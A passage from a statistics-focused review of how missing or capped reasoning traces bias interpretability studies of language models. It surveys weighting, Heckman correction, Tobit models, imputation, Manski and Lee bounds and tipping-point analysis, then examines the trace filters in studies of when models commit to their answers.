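Suppose a study analyses all 200 traces on easy problems, where 60% of a trace is redundant on average, and a random 50 of the 200 traces on hard problems, where 20% is. The unweighted average for the 250 analysed traces is 52%. Each hard trace had a one in four chance of selection, so it gets a weight of 4, and the weighted average is 40%, which is the correct average for all 400 traces.

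The Kaplan–Meier estimator is a special case. *Expert Kaplan-Meier Estimation* (Bladt and Furrer, 2023) sets out a known identity in which each finished case gets a weight of one over the estimated chance that its cap had not yet been reached. In the ten-trace example, the traces that finished by 3,000 tokens have a weight of 1, those that finished at 5,000 and 6,000 have 1.17, and those that finished at 10,000 and 12,000 have 1.56. The longer finished traces thus stand in for those that hit lower caps, but none is long enough to stand in for the one capped at 16,000.

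*Handling Missing Responses under Cluster Dependence with Applications to Language Model Evaluation* (Zeng, Arbour and colleagues, 2025) studies users' ratings of conversations with a language model, where many ratings are missing. It states the two conditions that weighting requires. The first is that ratings are missing at random given the recorded features. The second, positivity, is that $\pi(X_i)$ is above zero for every kind of case.

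They combine the weights with a regression that predicts each measurement from its features. If $\hat\mu(X_i)$ is the prediction, the estimate is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\hat\mu(X_i) + \frac{R_i\,\big(x_i - \hat\mu(X_i)\big)}{\hat\pi(X_i)}\right]$$

Statisticians call this estimate doubly robust, because in large samples it is correct if either the probabilities or the predictions are correct. Zeng and colleagues also allow for similarity between ratings by the same user. Traces for the same question are also similar to each other, so a study should calculate its uncertainty by resampling whole questions, not single traces.

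A hard length limit breaks positivity, because a trace above it has no chance of being kept. Every kept trace has a weight of 1, so the weighted average equals the plain average of the kept traces. The doubly robust version doesn't solve this either, because its regression must predict measurements for lengths at which it has no data.

### What repeated sampling can rescue

Researchers can use weighting again if they calculate the probabilities by question instead of by length. When a model has attempted each question several times, some attempts may fall below the limit and others above it. The kept attempts can then represent the dropped ones on the same question. In this invented example, researchers again measure what percentage of a trace is redundant.

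| Question | Attempts kept | Weight | Average of kept attempts | Average of dropped attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 of 10 | 1 | 60% | none dropped |
| B | 4 of 10 | 2.5 | 40% | 20% |
| C | 0 of 10 | none possible | none kept | 10% |

The plain average over the 14 kept attempts is 54%. Weighting restores question B to its proper share and gives 50% for questions A and B together. This assumes that B's long attempts average 40%, as its kept attempts do, but they average 20%, so the true figure for the two questions is 44%. With question C included, the true figure is 33%.

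Weighting by question, like the per-question average, works only if every question keeps at least one attempt and the measured quantity doesn't depend on length among attempts at the same question.

When researchers drop attempts for lack of memory, they still know whether each one was right, so they can improve the weights by also using correctness. If a question lost three of its four wrong attempts and none of its right ones, the remaining wrong attempt gets a weight of 4. This removes the bias caused by a distorted ratio of right to wrong attempts, but not the bias caused by differences between long and short wrong attempts.

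### Heckman's selection model

Heckman (1979), in *Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error*, proposed a method for data that are missing not at random. Heckman applied it to women's labour supply, where economists observe wages only for women who have chosen to work. The method uses one equation for whether a case enters the data and another for the measurement:

$$\text{kept if } \; w_i^\top\gamma + u_i > 0 \qquad\qquad x_i = v_i^\top\beta + \varepsilon_i$$

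For a reasoning trace, $v_i$ contains features that may affect the measurement $x_i$, such as the question's difficulty. The features in $w_i$ affect whether the study keeps the trace. The term $u_i$ covers everything else that affects retention, mainly whether this attempt ran shorter or longer than the question would suggest, and $\varepsilon_i$ is the unexplained part of the measurement. The model assumes that $u_i$ and $\varepsilon_i$ follow a joint normal distribution with correlation $\rho$. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of $\varepsilon_i$, the average measurement among kept traces is

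$$\mathrm{E}[x_i \mid \text{kept}] = v_i^\top\beta + \rho\sigma\,\lambda(w_i^\top\gamma), \qquad \lambda(a) = \frac{\phi(a)}{\Phi(a)}$$

where $\phi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and the cumulative distribution of the standard normal. The second term is the bias from selection, and it grows as the chance of keeping the trace falls. Suppose $\sigma$ is 20 percentage points and $\rho$ is 0.5, so that unexpectedly short attempts also tend to be more redundant. Kept traces then overstate redundancy by about 2 points where the chance of retention is 90%, by 8 points where it is 50%, and by 18 points where it is 10%.

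To estimate the model, the researcher first uses all traces, kept and dropped, to estimate the chance of retention with a probit regression (a regression for yes-or-no outcomes based on the normal distribution). This gives a value of $\lambda$ for each trace. The researcher then fits an ordinary regression to the kept traces with $\lambda$ as an extra variable, whose coefficient estimates $\rho\sigma$. Subtracting the $\lambda$ term gives a prediction for all traces, including the dropped ones.

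Under a fixed memory limit, the first equation must exclude trace length. Length alone determines which traces fit, so including it would leave nothing for $u_i$ to explain, and the model could not estimate the chance that a given question's trace is retained.

*Heckman-Corrected Epistemic Uncertainty* (Howe, 2026) compared this method with weighting on simulated data. A hidden factor affected both the measurement and the chance of observing it, with a correlation of 0.9. Howe checked how often intervals meant to contain 90% of new values did so in the region where selection had removed the most data.

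| Method | Share of values inside the 90% interval | Bias of the average |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 64.4% | 0.441 |
| Weighting with the exact probabilities | 43.1% | 0.678 |
| Heckman, two steps, with a variable that affects only selection | 88.9% | 0.002 |
| Heckman, two steps, without such a variable | 40.3% | 0.778 |

Weighting made the results worse because it gave more influence to the few remaining cases in that region, which the hidden factor had distorted most. The exact probabilities did not help because they depended on the recorded features and not on the hidden factor.

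The method's main weakness, shown in the last row, is that it needs a variable in $w_i$ that changes the chance of selection but has no direct effect on the measurement. Economists call such a variable an instrument. Without one, $\lambda$ depends on the same features as the measurement, and the model can separate the effect of selection from the features' direct effect only by relying on the exact curve that the normal distribution implies.

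Another version of the method, which estimates both equations at once, gave a misleading result without the instrument. Its average was off by 0.582, but its intervals were so wide that they still contained 84.7% of values, which looks nearly adequate. Howe also fitted the model without an instrument to published tables of benchmark scores, where researchers choose which results to report. In 8 of 13 fits, the estimated correlation reached its limit of plus or minus 1, a sign that the data could not determine it.

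Reasoning traces fit the normality assumption poorly, because many of the measured quantities are fractions between 0 and 1 and loops can produce a separate cluster of very long traces. Finding an instrument among existing records is also hard. The question's difficulty and the reasoning-effort setting both affect trace length, but they probably affect the mechanism too.

### Assigning caps or memory at random

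Researchers can create an instrument by assigning token caps or GPU memory at random. The assignment affects which traces they can analyse but not an attention head's activity, as long as the prompt doesn't include the cap and the software computes the same result on every GPU. Howe suggests similar sources of randomness in machine learning, such as experiments that allocate computing budgets partly by chance.

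The assignment also makes the weights known instead of estimated. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (Davidov, Feldman and colleagues, 2025) uses known weights to study how many responses a model gives to a prompt before one is unsafe. Unsafe responses can be so rare that none appears among the responses the researchers can generate. They therefore set a limit on the number of responses for each prompt by a random rule, which let them calculate the chance of every limit exactly.

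Suppose a study caps each reasoning trace at 4,000 tokens with probability 50%, 16,000 with probability 30% and 64,000 with probability 20%.

| Natural length of the trace | Chance that the trace finishes within its cap | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 4,000 tokens | 100% | 1 |
| 4,001 to 16,000 | 50% | 2 |
| 16,001 to 64,000 | 20% | 5 |
| Over 64,000 | 0% | none possible |

The weighted average of any internal measurement is then an unbiased estimate of its average over all traces of up to 64,000 tokens. The study generates at most 19,600 tokens per attempt on average, less than a third of the maximum if every attempt could run to 64,000. The same scheme works for memory limits if a random subset of traces is sent to a larger GPU.

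These weights avoid the failure in Howe's simulation because no hidden factor affects which traces are kept. Retention depends only on chance and the trace's length, which researchers know for every trace that finished. The weights also require no assumption about normal distributions. Random assignment therefore makes Heckman's correction largely unnecessary within the range of the caps.

Davidov and colleagues allow the cap to depend on the prompt but not on the model's responses. A study could give hard questions a better chance of a high cap, as long as it calculates the weights separately for those questions. But it must not extend a trace when the model seems close to an answer, because the extended traces would then differ from others of the same length.

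Large weights make the result less precise. If only 2% of attempts get the highest cap, each long trace has a weight of 50, and one unusual trace can shift the average. Davidov and colleagues show that their statistical guarantee weakens as the largest weight grows, so their design limits the weights.

Research on logic solvers offers a precedent for handling both time and memory limits. Krüger, Lorenz and Wörz (2022), in *Too much information*, ran a solver about 265,000 times on variants of 53 logical formulas. Some runs took more than ten days, so they gave each run a time limit of 5,000 seconds plus a random amount averaging 12 hours, and applied the Kaplan–Meier estimator. They entirely excluded five other formulas because the solver ran out of memory on some variants, and they could not know how it would have performed with enough memory.

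The random part of those time limits had no maximum, so even a very long run had some chance of finishing. Token caps and GPU memory do have a maximum, so a study never observes a complete trace longer than its largest cap, no matter how it assigns the caps, and reweighting the observed traces cannot account for longer ones. Heckman's model does produce an estimate for these longer traces, but that estimate again depends on assuming a normal distribution.

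### Tobit models and multiple imputation

A Tobit model is a regression for an outcome that researchers can observe only up to a limit, and Heckman's 1977 working paper treats models of this kind together with sample selection. For traces, the natural outcome is the logarithm of length:

$$\log L_i = v_i^\top\beta + \varepsilon_i, \qquad \varepsilon_i \sim N(0, \sigma^2)$$

In the model's likelihood, a finished trace contributes the probability density of its length, and a capped trace contributes the probability of exceeding the cap. The model can therefore estimate how length depends on difficulty without dropping the capped traces. Unlike the Kaplan–Meier estimator, it also predicts lengths beyond the cap, but those predictions depend on the assumed distribution. They would be poor if lengths fall into two clusters, as when most traces finish early and the rest get stuck in loops. The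 model is also unsuitable for an attention head's score in a dropped trace, because researchers don't have even a lower limit for the missing score.

Multiple imputation fills in each missing value several times, with random draws from a model of what the value could be. The researcher analyses each completed dataset and averages the results. With $m$ datasets, the variance of the combined estimate is

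$$\bar U + \left(1 + \frac{1}{m}\right)B$$

where $\bar U$ is the average variance within a dataset and $B$ is the variance between the datasets' estimates. The standard version assumes that the data are missing at random. After an out-of-memory exclusion, the model could draw on the dropped trace's question, length, text and answer.

This works well for a trace that a disk failure removed, because similar traces remain. For traces above a memory limit, the model has to extrapolate from shorter ones. Suppose the redundant share averages 70% in kept traces of 2,000 tokens and 60% in kept traces of 6,000. At least two patterns fit these averages equally well. If the share falls by the same amount for every additional token, it is 25% at 20,000 tokens. If it falls by the same amount each time the length triples, it is about 49%.

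The variance formula doesn't include this uncertainty if all the imputations come from the same model, so the interval can be far too narrow. Wolfson and colleagues raise the same concern about filling in patients' unknown survival times, where a method may perform poorly if it assumes the wrong distribution. Running the imputation under several patterns would show how much the conclusion depends on the choice of pattern.

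## Bounds and sensitivity analyses

Multiple imputation and the other methods above rely on assumptions about the dropped traces. Researchers can instead calculate the most that a result could change, whatever those traces contain, or how unusual the traces would have to be to overturn the result.

### Worst-case bounds

The full average is a weighted average of the kept and dropped traces, as in the bias formula:

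$$\bar x = (1-p)\,\bar x_K + p\,\bar x_D$$

A study that counts its exclusions knows $p$ and $\bar x_K$ but not $\bar x_D$. Many measures can only lie between 0 and 1, such as the fraction of a trace that comes after the model has settled on its answer. Their average over the dropped traces must then lie between 0 and 1 too. Setting $\bar x_D$ first to 0 and then to 1 gives

$$(1-p)\,\bar x_K \;\le\; \bar x \;\le\; (1-p)\,\bar x_K + p$$

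The interval is as wide as the share of traces dropped. Economists call its two ends Manski bounds. Manski (2026) points out in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* that a larger sample does not narrow the interval, because it adds missing values along with observed ones. On other scales, the width is the share missing times the range of the scale. For ratings from 1 to $M$, *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (2026) gives the width as $(M-1)$ times the share missing.

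Wei and colleagues lost 56 of 620 logic puzzles, or 9.0%. For any measure between 0 and 1, the average over all 620 puzzles is therefore known only to within a range 9 percentage points wide. If the kept puzzles averaged 70%, the average for all 620 would lie between 63.7% and 72.7%. The range extends further below 70% than above it because the lost puzzles could average up to 70 points lower than the kept ones but at most 30 points higher.

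These bounds don't account for sampling error. *Counterfactual Evaluation of Peer-Review Assignment Policies* (2023) accounts for it with a procedure by Imbens and Manski, which moves each bound outward by a multiple of its standard error. If each bound in the example had a standard error of 1.2 points, the interval would widen to roughly 62–75%.

Partial information about incomplete records can narrow the bounds enough to exclude the average computed from complete records alone. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (2026) gave a model 8,640 tasks, and 185 responses hit the token limit. Accuracy is 83.46% if all 185 are counted as wrong and 85.60% if all are counted as right. The accuracy on complete responses, 85.29%, lies within that range. The study also sorted the tasks into 1,440 groups of six and counted a group as a success only if all six answers were right. Of the 144 groups with an incomplete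 response, 120 had already failed because of another answer. Only the other 24 were undecided, so the true success rate lies between 34.86% and 36.53%. Dropping all 144 groups gives 38.73%, which is above the upper bound.

### How much must be missing to reverse a claim

Suppose a study reports that more than half of the average trace is redundant. The claim can be false only if the lower bound is below one half. For a general threshold $c$ below the kept average, this requires

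$$(1-p)\,\bar x_K < c \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > 1 - \frac{c}{\bar x_K}$$

If the kept units average 0.70, the average over all units can be below 0.50 only if more than $1 - 0.50/0.70$, or 28.6%, of all units are missing.

| Kept average | Share that must be missing before the true average can be below 50% |
|---|---|
| 55% | 9.1% |
| 60% | 16.7% |
| 70% | 28.6% |
| 80% | 37.5% |
| 90% | 44.4% |

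With a loss of 9.0%, a kept average of 55% would be just high enough to guarantee that the true average is above one half. For a claim that an average is below $c$, the upper bound guarantees the claim as long as the missing fraction is below $(c - \bar x_K)/(1 - \bar x_K)$. With a kept average of 40%, the true average could be above one half if more than 16.7% of the units were missing.

### When the average is over tokens

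For a per-token average, the 28.6% is a share of tokens, and a much smaller share of traces can reach it. If the dropped traces are on average $\lambda$ times as long as the kept ones, the share of traces needed is $0.4/(\lambda + 0.4)$, which is 7.4% when $\lambda = 5$ and 3.8% when $\lambda = 10$. Losing 56 of 620 traces is enough once the dropped traces are on average a little over four times as long as the rest.

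A token cap makes the share of tokens uncertain, because the full lengths of the capped traces are unknown. In an invented example, 564 finished traces average 4,000 tokens, 70% of those tokens are redundant, and 56 more traces hit a cap of 16,000 tokens.

| Average natural length of capped traces | Share of all tokens | Bounds on the redundant share |
|---|---|---|
| 16,000 tokens (the minimum) | 28% | 50–79% |
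| 32,000 tokens | 44% | 39–83% |
| 128,000 tokens | 76% | 17–93% |

If trace length has no upper limit, the capped traces could contain almost all the tokens, and the bounds would approach 0% and 100%. Researchers can use the model's context window as the limit, though the interval may still be very wide. They can also restrict the target population to the first 16,000 tokens of every trace. The weight is then known, and the first row applies.

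### Measures that have no limits

Worst-case bounds on a mean need the measured quantity to have a smallest and a largest possible value. Many measurements of a model's internals have no such limits. For example, a logit difference, the gap between the raw scores a model gives to two possible next tokens, can be any positive or negative number. One dropped trace with an extreme value could move the average by any amount. Manski and *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) both note that the method fails for unbounded outcomes.

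The Kullback–Leibler divergence is never negative, so its average over all traces is at least $(1-p)\,\bar x_K$, but that average has no upper bound. If a study averages the logarithm of the divergence instead, as Bogdan and colleagues did, the average has no lower bound either.

Medians are easier to bound than means. If 9% of traces are missing, the median of the full set lies between the 45th and 55th percentiles of the kept traces, however extreme the missing values are. The share of traces in which a measure exceeds a fixed threshold can also be bounded, because a share always lies between 0 and 1. A study of logit differences could report the median or this share next to its mean.

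### Whether the bounds are too wide to be useful

The usual objection to worst-case bounds is that they are too wide to rule out much. The statistician William Cochran helped to propose a version for surveys in 1954, but by 1977 he considered the resulting errors too large to be useful. *Training, Wages, and Sample Selection* (Lee, 2008) gives an example from a randomised evaluation of Job Corps, a US training programme for disadvantaged young people. Wages exist only for people with jobs, and more than 40% of the participants had no job four years after the study began. The worst-case bounds on the programme's effect on wages ran from −75% to +80%.

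Manski replies that a wide interval accurately describes what the data show without further assumptions. Narrowing it requires stronger assumptions, which make the conclusion less credible, a tradeoff Manski calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility. The objection also matters little when few units are missing, as with the logic puzzles.

A more practical criticism is that bounds discard information. *Instrumental Variables* (2014) observes that two datasets can have the same bounds even though only one contains clear evidence of an effect in some subgroup, and suggests reporting an estimate for that subgroup alongside the bounds. For reasoning traces, this would mean reporting the bounds for all traces and the average for traces under the limit, with a label saying that the average covers only those traces.

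Researchers can also narrow the bounds by adding one weak assumption at a time. If they assume only that long traces are no more redundant than short ones, the average over the kept traces becomes the upper bound. In the puzzle example, this shrinks the interval from 63.7–72.7% to 63.7–70%. But the evidence of repeated checking in long traces makes even this assumption doubtful.

### Deciding what counts as missing

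Clinical trial regulators have detailed guidance on analyses between these extremes. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on Missing Data in Confirmatory Clinical Trials* (2010) advises against using only complete cases for the main analysis of a confirmatory trial. It accepts this in exploratory research, and much of interpretability is exploratory. It sets no maximum on how much data can be missing.

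The FDA's *E9(R1) Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (2021), the US edition of an international guideline, has researchers start with an estimand, a precise description of the effect they want to estimate. The estimand determines which absent values count as missing data. If a trial ends before a patient's outcome occurs, the outcome is missing. Measurements after a patient's death don't exist, so the estimand has to account for the death.

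Whether a trace that hits a cap of 16,000 tokens has missing data depends on the research question. Nothing is missing if the question is how the model performs under that cap, because running out of tokens is one of the possible outcomes. If the question is how the model reasons when allowed to finish, the rest of the trace is missing. A looping trace has no settling point, just as a patient who has died has no later measurements. If a trace belongs to the target population, dropping it for lack of memory always creates missing data, because the measurement could be made on a larger GPU.

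### Delta adjustment and tipping points

A pattern-mixture model describes the kept and dropped cases separately, then combines them in proportion to their numbers. For an average, the simplest pattern-mixture model is the weighted average at the start of this section, with

$$\bar x_D = m + \delta$$

Here $m$ is the average that the dropped traces would have if they were missing at random, predicted from kept traces on similar questions, and $\delta$ is the difference between their actual average and $m$. The researcher cannot estimate $\delta$ from the kept traces, so they repeat the analysis over a range of values. This method is called delta adjustment. A US National Research Council panel recommended it in 2010 as transparent and easy to interpret, according to the *Statistical analysis plan for the COMPARE trial*, a trial of speech therapies.

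Suppose again that a study keeps 564 of 620 traces and that 70% of the kept tokens are redundant. The study lost the other 56 traces to out-of-memory errors, so their lengths are known. They are five times as long as the kept traces on average and contain 33% of all tokens. Kept traces on similar questions suggest that 60% of the missing tokens are redundant.

| $\delta$ (percentage points) | Redundant share of dropped tokens | Redundant share of all tokens |
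|---|---|---|
| +40 | 100% | 80% |
| 0 | 60% | 67% |
| −20 | 40% | 60% |
| −40 | 20% | 53% |
| −50 | 10% | 50% |
| −60 | 0% | 47% |

The first and last rows are the worst-case bounds. By themselves, they show only that the claim "most tokens are redundant" could be false. The full table shows that it would be false only if less than about 10% of the dropped tokens were redundant, which is 50 percentage points below the prediction. The value of $\delta$ at which a conclusion changes is its tipping point. *Bounding causal effects with an unknown mixture of informative and non-informative missingness* describes a tipping-point analysis as a bound solved in reverse. Solving the same equation for the share missing instead of $\delta$ gives the 28.6% threshold.

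A tipping point is useful only if researchers have some idea of which departures are plausible. *A pragmatic workflow for handling missing PROM data in registry studies*, which covers patients' reports of their own health, recommends comparing the tipping point with the smallest difference that matters to patients. In its worked example, a result is stable if the tipping point exceeds 10 points and unstable if it is under 5, but other questionnaires need other limits. Interpretability has no established equivalent, but researchers could compare the tipping point with differences among the kept traces. If redundancy varies by only 20 points between the easiest and hardest questions, a gap of 50 points would be surprising, though still possible. The COMPARE plan treats a result as equivocal if any plausible $\delta$ overturns it, so researchers should choose the plausible range before they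 see the result.

Comparisons need a separate $\delta$ for each group. The SMART4MD trial of an app for people with mild cognitive impairment, reported in *Effects of the Digital App*, added the same $\delta$ to the imputed values in both groups. When both groups have the same share of missing values, a common shift doesn't change the difference between them. A comparison of two reasoning models should therefore include cases where only one model's dropped traces differ from their predicted values. The European guideline suggests a separate assumption for each reason data are missing, which here could mean one $\delta$ for loops and another for ordinary long traces.

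Agreement between several methods is weak evidence if they share an assumption. The European Medicines Agency says that similar results from methods with the same or similar assumptions are not an adequate sensitivity analysis. For example, three ways of weighting the kept traces by difficulty could agree closely and all be wrong for the same reason.

### Plotting the measure against length

Plotting the measure against length for the kept traces helps to choose a range for $\delta$ and needs no new hardware. A flat line gives some support to using the kept average for longer traces, while a slope suggests the direction of the bias. The plot should also show how many traces the memory limit removed, so that readers can see how far they would have to extend the line.

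A plot of results against trace length can't show a change that begins beyond the memory limit. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) sorted each model's MATH500 responses into ten equal groups by length. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy peaked at 93.3% in the third and fourth groups and stayed roughly level through the eighth, then fell to 62.2% in the ninth and 44.4% in the tenth. If a memory limit had removed the longest fifth of the responses, the plot would have ended on the plateau, and extrapolating from it would have missed the drop. For Qwen3-30B-Thinking, the longest group was only a few points below the best one, so the same extrapolation would have worked well. A researcher who had only the shorter responses could not have known which model would show the drop.

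The process that produces the answer can also change as strings get longer. Dai and Fan classified 697 wrong traces from their counting tasks, and in 434 of them the model's number did not follow from its visible reasoning. A measure of how strongly the answer depends on the reasoning could therefore be steady across short strings and very different for long ones.

A model's average trace length is also not a reliable guide to how often its traces exceed the limit. In *Learning from Supervision with Semantic and Episodic Memory* (2025), a GPT-OSS model used far fewer tokens per question than Qwen3-Thinking on tasks about preferences, but exceeded the limit of 8,192 tokens more often. The GPT-OSS model's trace lengths varied more, and a manual check showed that it was prone to loops.

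### Lowering the cap on purpose

The other check is the lowered-cap test. Researchers whose study had a limit of 16,000 tokens, for example, repeat the analysis as if the limit had been 8,000 and then 4,000, dropping every trace above the lower limit. They still have the measurements from the dropped traces, so they can see how large an error the lower limit causes and whether a correction, such as weighting by question, removes it.

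*Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* gives three example responses by Qwen3-8B that illustrate the procedure on a very small scale. Each tries to find the least odd prime factor of $2019^8 + 1$. One gave the right answer after 1,478 tokens, one gave a wrong answer after 3,032, and one hit the cap of 4,096. Accuracy among finished responses is 50%, but it would be 100% with an artificial cap of 2,000, so the result depends heavily on the cap. The worst-case bounds are 33–67% under the real cap and 33–100% under the artificial one.

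A result that stays the same as the token cap rises is stronger evidence when few traces remain unfinished at the highest cap tested. In one experiment in *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), raising the cap from 256 to 1,024 tokens improved 197 of 512 answers and harmed none. In another, answers at caps of 1,024 and 4,096 tokens agreed on 99.47% of 1,319 questions. Mean token use rose by only 2.9, so nearly all the responses must have finished under the lower cap.

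A steady trend under lower caps can also be misleading. Accuracy averaged over questions may rise with each increase in the cap, because more questions have at least one finished trace. It can then level off or fall once the cap is high enough to include long traces that are mostly wrong. A test that uses only low caps would show only the rise.

Rankings can reverse in the same way. *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (2025) compared models on problems from an international programming contest. DeepSeek-R1-0528 and Qwen3-235B-A22B did better at short reasoning lengths, but the GPT-OSS models overtook them with larger token budgets. If every cap in a test is below the length at which the ranking reverses, the wrong ranking will look stable.

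### Lee's bounds for comparisons

When an experiment changes which traces survive the cap, Lee's method can give much narrower bounds on the effect than Manski's. Lee developed it for the Job Corps data, where the programme affected who had a job and therefore whose wages were observable. The method removes the surplus of observed cases from the group that has more of them, once from the top of the distribution and once from the bottom. If $s_A$ is the larger share of cases kept and $s_B$ the smaller, the proportion to trim from group A is

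$$\frac{s_A - s_B}{s_A}$$

In a hypothetical experiment, researchers suppress an attention head in 1,000 randomly chosen runs and leave another 1,000 normal. Suppression makes traces longer, so only 800 altered runs finish, compared with 900 normal ones. Of the finished runs, 600 altered ones (75%) and 720 normal ones (80%) give the right answer. The researchers trim 100 of the 900 normal runs, leaving 800. If all 100 gave wrong answers, the remaining accuracy is 90%, and if all gave right answers, it is 77.5%. Suppression therefore lowers accuracy by between 2.5 and 15 points. Manski's bounds for all the runs range from a loss of 22 points to a gain of 8, so they don't show whether suppression lowers or raises accuracy.

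Besides random assignment, the method assumes monotonicity, meaning the intervention can affect inclusion in only one direction. Here, suppressing the head must never allow a run to finish that would otherwise have hit the cap. Lee notes that researchers can't test this from the outcomes, the assignment and the record of who remains in the sample. The assumption is strong for a reasoning model, because suppressing a head might lengthen some traces and stop others from looping. Lee also describes a version by Zhang and Rubin that drops monotonicity but works only if the shares of runs kept in the two groups add up to more than 100%. In this example, it gives a range from a loss of 29 points to a gain of 11.

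In the Job Corps data, Lee's method ruled out wage effects below −3.7% and above 11.2%, after allowing for sampling error. But these bounds apply only to people who would have had a job with or without the programme. In the trace experiment, the corresponding group is the runs that would finish with or without the suppression, so the bounds don't cover the head's effect in traces that exceed the cap either way.

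## Findings about when a model settles on its answer

Forced answering shows that reasoning models often keep writing long after their answer has stopped changing. Scalena and colleagues conclude that how early a model settles depends mainly on the model, while Boppana and colleagues conclude that it depends on how hard the question is. Hard questions produce many of the longest traces, so dropping those traces could affect both this disagreement and estimates of how much reasoning is redundant.

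### The commitment-boundary study

Scalena and colleagues ran gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and gemma-4-26B on MATH-500, the AIME 2025, ZebraLogic and GPQA-Diamond. They forced an answer before any reasoning and again after every sentence of the trace. Each time they recorded the answer and the probability of its first token, which served as the model's confidence. If $p_i$ is the confidence after sentence $i$ of $n$, the commitment boundary is the sentence with the largest rise:

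$$i^* = \underset{1 \le i \le n}{\arg\max}\,(p_i - p_{i-1})$$

Every trace has a largest rise in confidence, even when confidence grows gradually, so finding a boundary does not show that the model decided suddenly. The size of the rise is better evidence. For gpt-oss-20b on MATH-500, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest, and most confidence values were close to either the starting level or the final one.

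The boundary came after 13–23% of the tokens in gemma-4-26B's traces, depending on the dataset, and after 43–68% in gpt-oss-20b's. The study calls the text after the boundary epiphenomenal, meaning it has little or no effect on the answer.

To test this, the researchers altered numbers in gpt-oss-20b's AIME traces by up to five in either direction. In one version, they cut the trace off at the boundary and altered numbers before it. In the other, they kept the whole trace and altered only numbers after the boundary. With 20% of the numbers altered, the model still gave its original answer in 61% of runs in the first version and 95% in the second. With 50% altered, those rates fell to 27% and 72%.

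The second version is a milder test, because the model can still read the intact reasoning before the boundary. Altering half of the later numbers still changed the answer in 28% of runs, so the later text has some effect.

Before the boundary, the models often gave intermediate guesses that differed from their final answer when forced to answer. For gpt-oss-20b on MATH-500, the median trace had 252 tokens with no intermediate guesses, 366 with one, 488 with two or three, and 893 with four or more. The logic puzzles showed the same pattern in much longer traces, but the AIME problems showed no significant relationship. Part of the pattern arises because longer traces have more sentences at which a forced answer can differ. Still, a study that drops its longest traces probably loses many of those in which the model changed its answer most often.

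### Which traces the study left out

A trace had to pass five filters to enter the analysis.

| Filter | Traces it removes | Named in the limitations section |
|---|---|---|
| Limit of 16,384 tokens | Traces that would have run longer | No |
| No correct answer without reasoning | Traces on questions the model can answer at once | Yes |
| Confidence in the correct answer rises by at least 0.5 | Traces in which reasoning helps little | No |
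| No first-token collision | Traces in which a different forced answer starts with the same token as the final one | Yes |
| At most four valid traces per question, excluding out-of-memory errors (Qwen3-14B and gemma-4-26B only) | Surplus traces and those that exceed GPU memory | No |

The study mentions the out-of-memory exclusion only in an appendix on generation settings. Its limitations section names two other filters and says they favour problems where reasoning helps and answers that are easy to tell apart by their first token.

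Several of the filters, including some unrelated to memory, probably remove long traces more often than short ones. One filter removes a whole trace if the forced answer at any sentence differs from the final answer but begins with the same token. In the study's example, the final answer is 49, and earlier forced answers of 420 and 406 also begin with the token "4". A trace of 400 sentences has ten times as many chances to be removed this way as a trace of 40, and traces with many intermediate guesses are especially likely to be removed.

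Applied as described, the confidence filter would also remove most traces that end in a wrong answer, and those traces tend to be long. Some wrong traces evidently remained, because in a later experiment complete MATH-500 traces were right only 80% of the time.

The limit of four traces per question can hide the loss of traces that run out of memory. The researchers sampled eight attempts per question from Qwen3-14B and gemma-4-26B. If the four longest attempts at a question run out of memory and the four shortest are valid, the question still contributes four traces, so the loss of the long ones doesn't lower the final count.

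The study doesn't report how many traces each filter removed, but its table of collision rates gives the number of traces it checked for collisions. These counts come before at least some of the other filters. On MATH-500, the counts for Qwen3-14B and gemma-4-26B exceed four traces per question, and the count for gpt-oss-20b drops from 7,883 to 4,366 in the analysis of intermediate guesses. The table below compares the counts with the number of traces the researchers would have sampled if they used every question.

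| Model | MATH-500 | AIME 2025 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 7,883 of 8,000 (99%) | 367 of 480 (76%) | 1,432 of 3,168 (45%) |
| Qwen3-14B | 2,852 of 4,000 (71%) | 124 of 240 (52%) | 1,210 of 1,584 (76%) |
| gemma-4-26B | 2,855 of 4,000 (71%) | 90 of 240 (38%) | 1,004 of 1,584 (63%) |

For all three models, a larger share of traces is missing on the AIME than on MATH-500. A length limit would produce this pattern, but length may not be the cause. More than half of gpt-oss-20b's possible traces on GPQA-Diamond are also missing, even though the median length of the kept traces was only about 700 to 1,700 tokens, depending on the number of guesses. The limit is about ten times the typical length of the kept traces, so it is unlikely to have removed most of the traces. The researchers may have used fewer questions or attempts on that dataset.

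Whatever the cause, the losses are large enough to matter for some results. In gemma-4-26B's traces, 77–87% of the tokens come after the boundary. By the reversal threshold for worst-case bounds, the average share over all traces could be below half only if at least 35–43% of them were missing. On MATH-500, 29% are missing, which is below that range, but on the AIME, 62% are missing, which is well above it. Collisions affected 51 of the 90 remaining AIME traces, so at most 39 of a possible 240 support the result for that model and dataset. This calculation includes every missing trace in the target population, which is too strict if the study is only about traces in which reasoning changes the answer.

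### Evidence that difficulty matters

Boppana and colleagues compared what a model's activations reveal about its answer with what its text reveals. They tested DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B on multiple-choice questions from a corrected version of MMLU, which mostly requires recall, and from GPQA-Diamond, which requires several steps of reasoning. At each point in a trace, a probe predicted the final answer from the activations. A second language model read the text so far and either predicted the first model's answer or reported that it couldn't tell.

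The researchers call reasoning performative when the probe can predict the answer well before the reader can. They measured this as the difference between how fast the probe's accuracy and the reader's accuracy rise over a trace. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. GPT-OSS-120B scored 0.435 on MMLU and 0.227 on GPQA-Diamond. The scores fell in the same order when the researchers replaced the probe with forced answering.

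In 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 traces on MMLU, the probe was at least 90% confident of the final answer at every step. These traces had fewer than half as many reversals and reconsiderations per step as the others. On the same questions, probes could predict the final answer earlier in the full DeepSeek-R1 than in its smaller distilled versions, for which the questions are harder.

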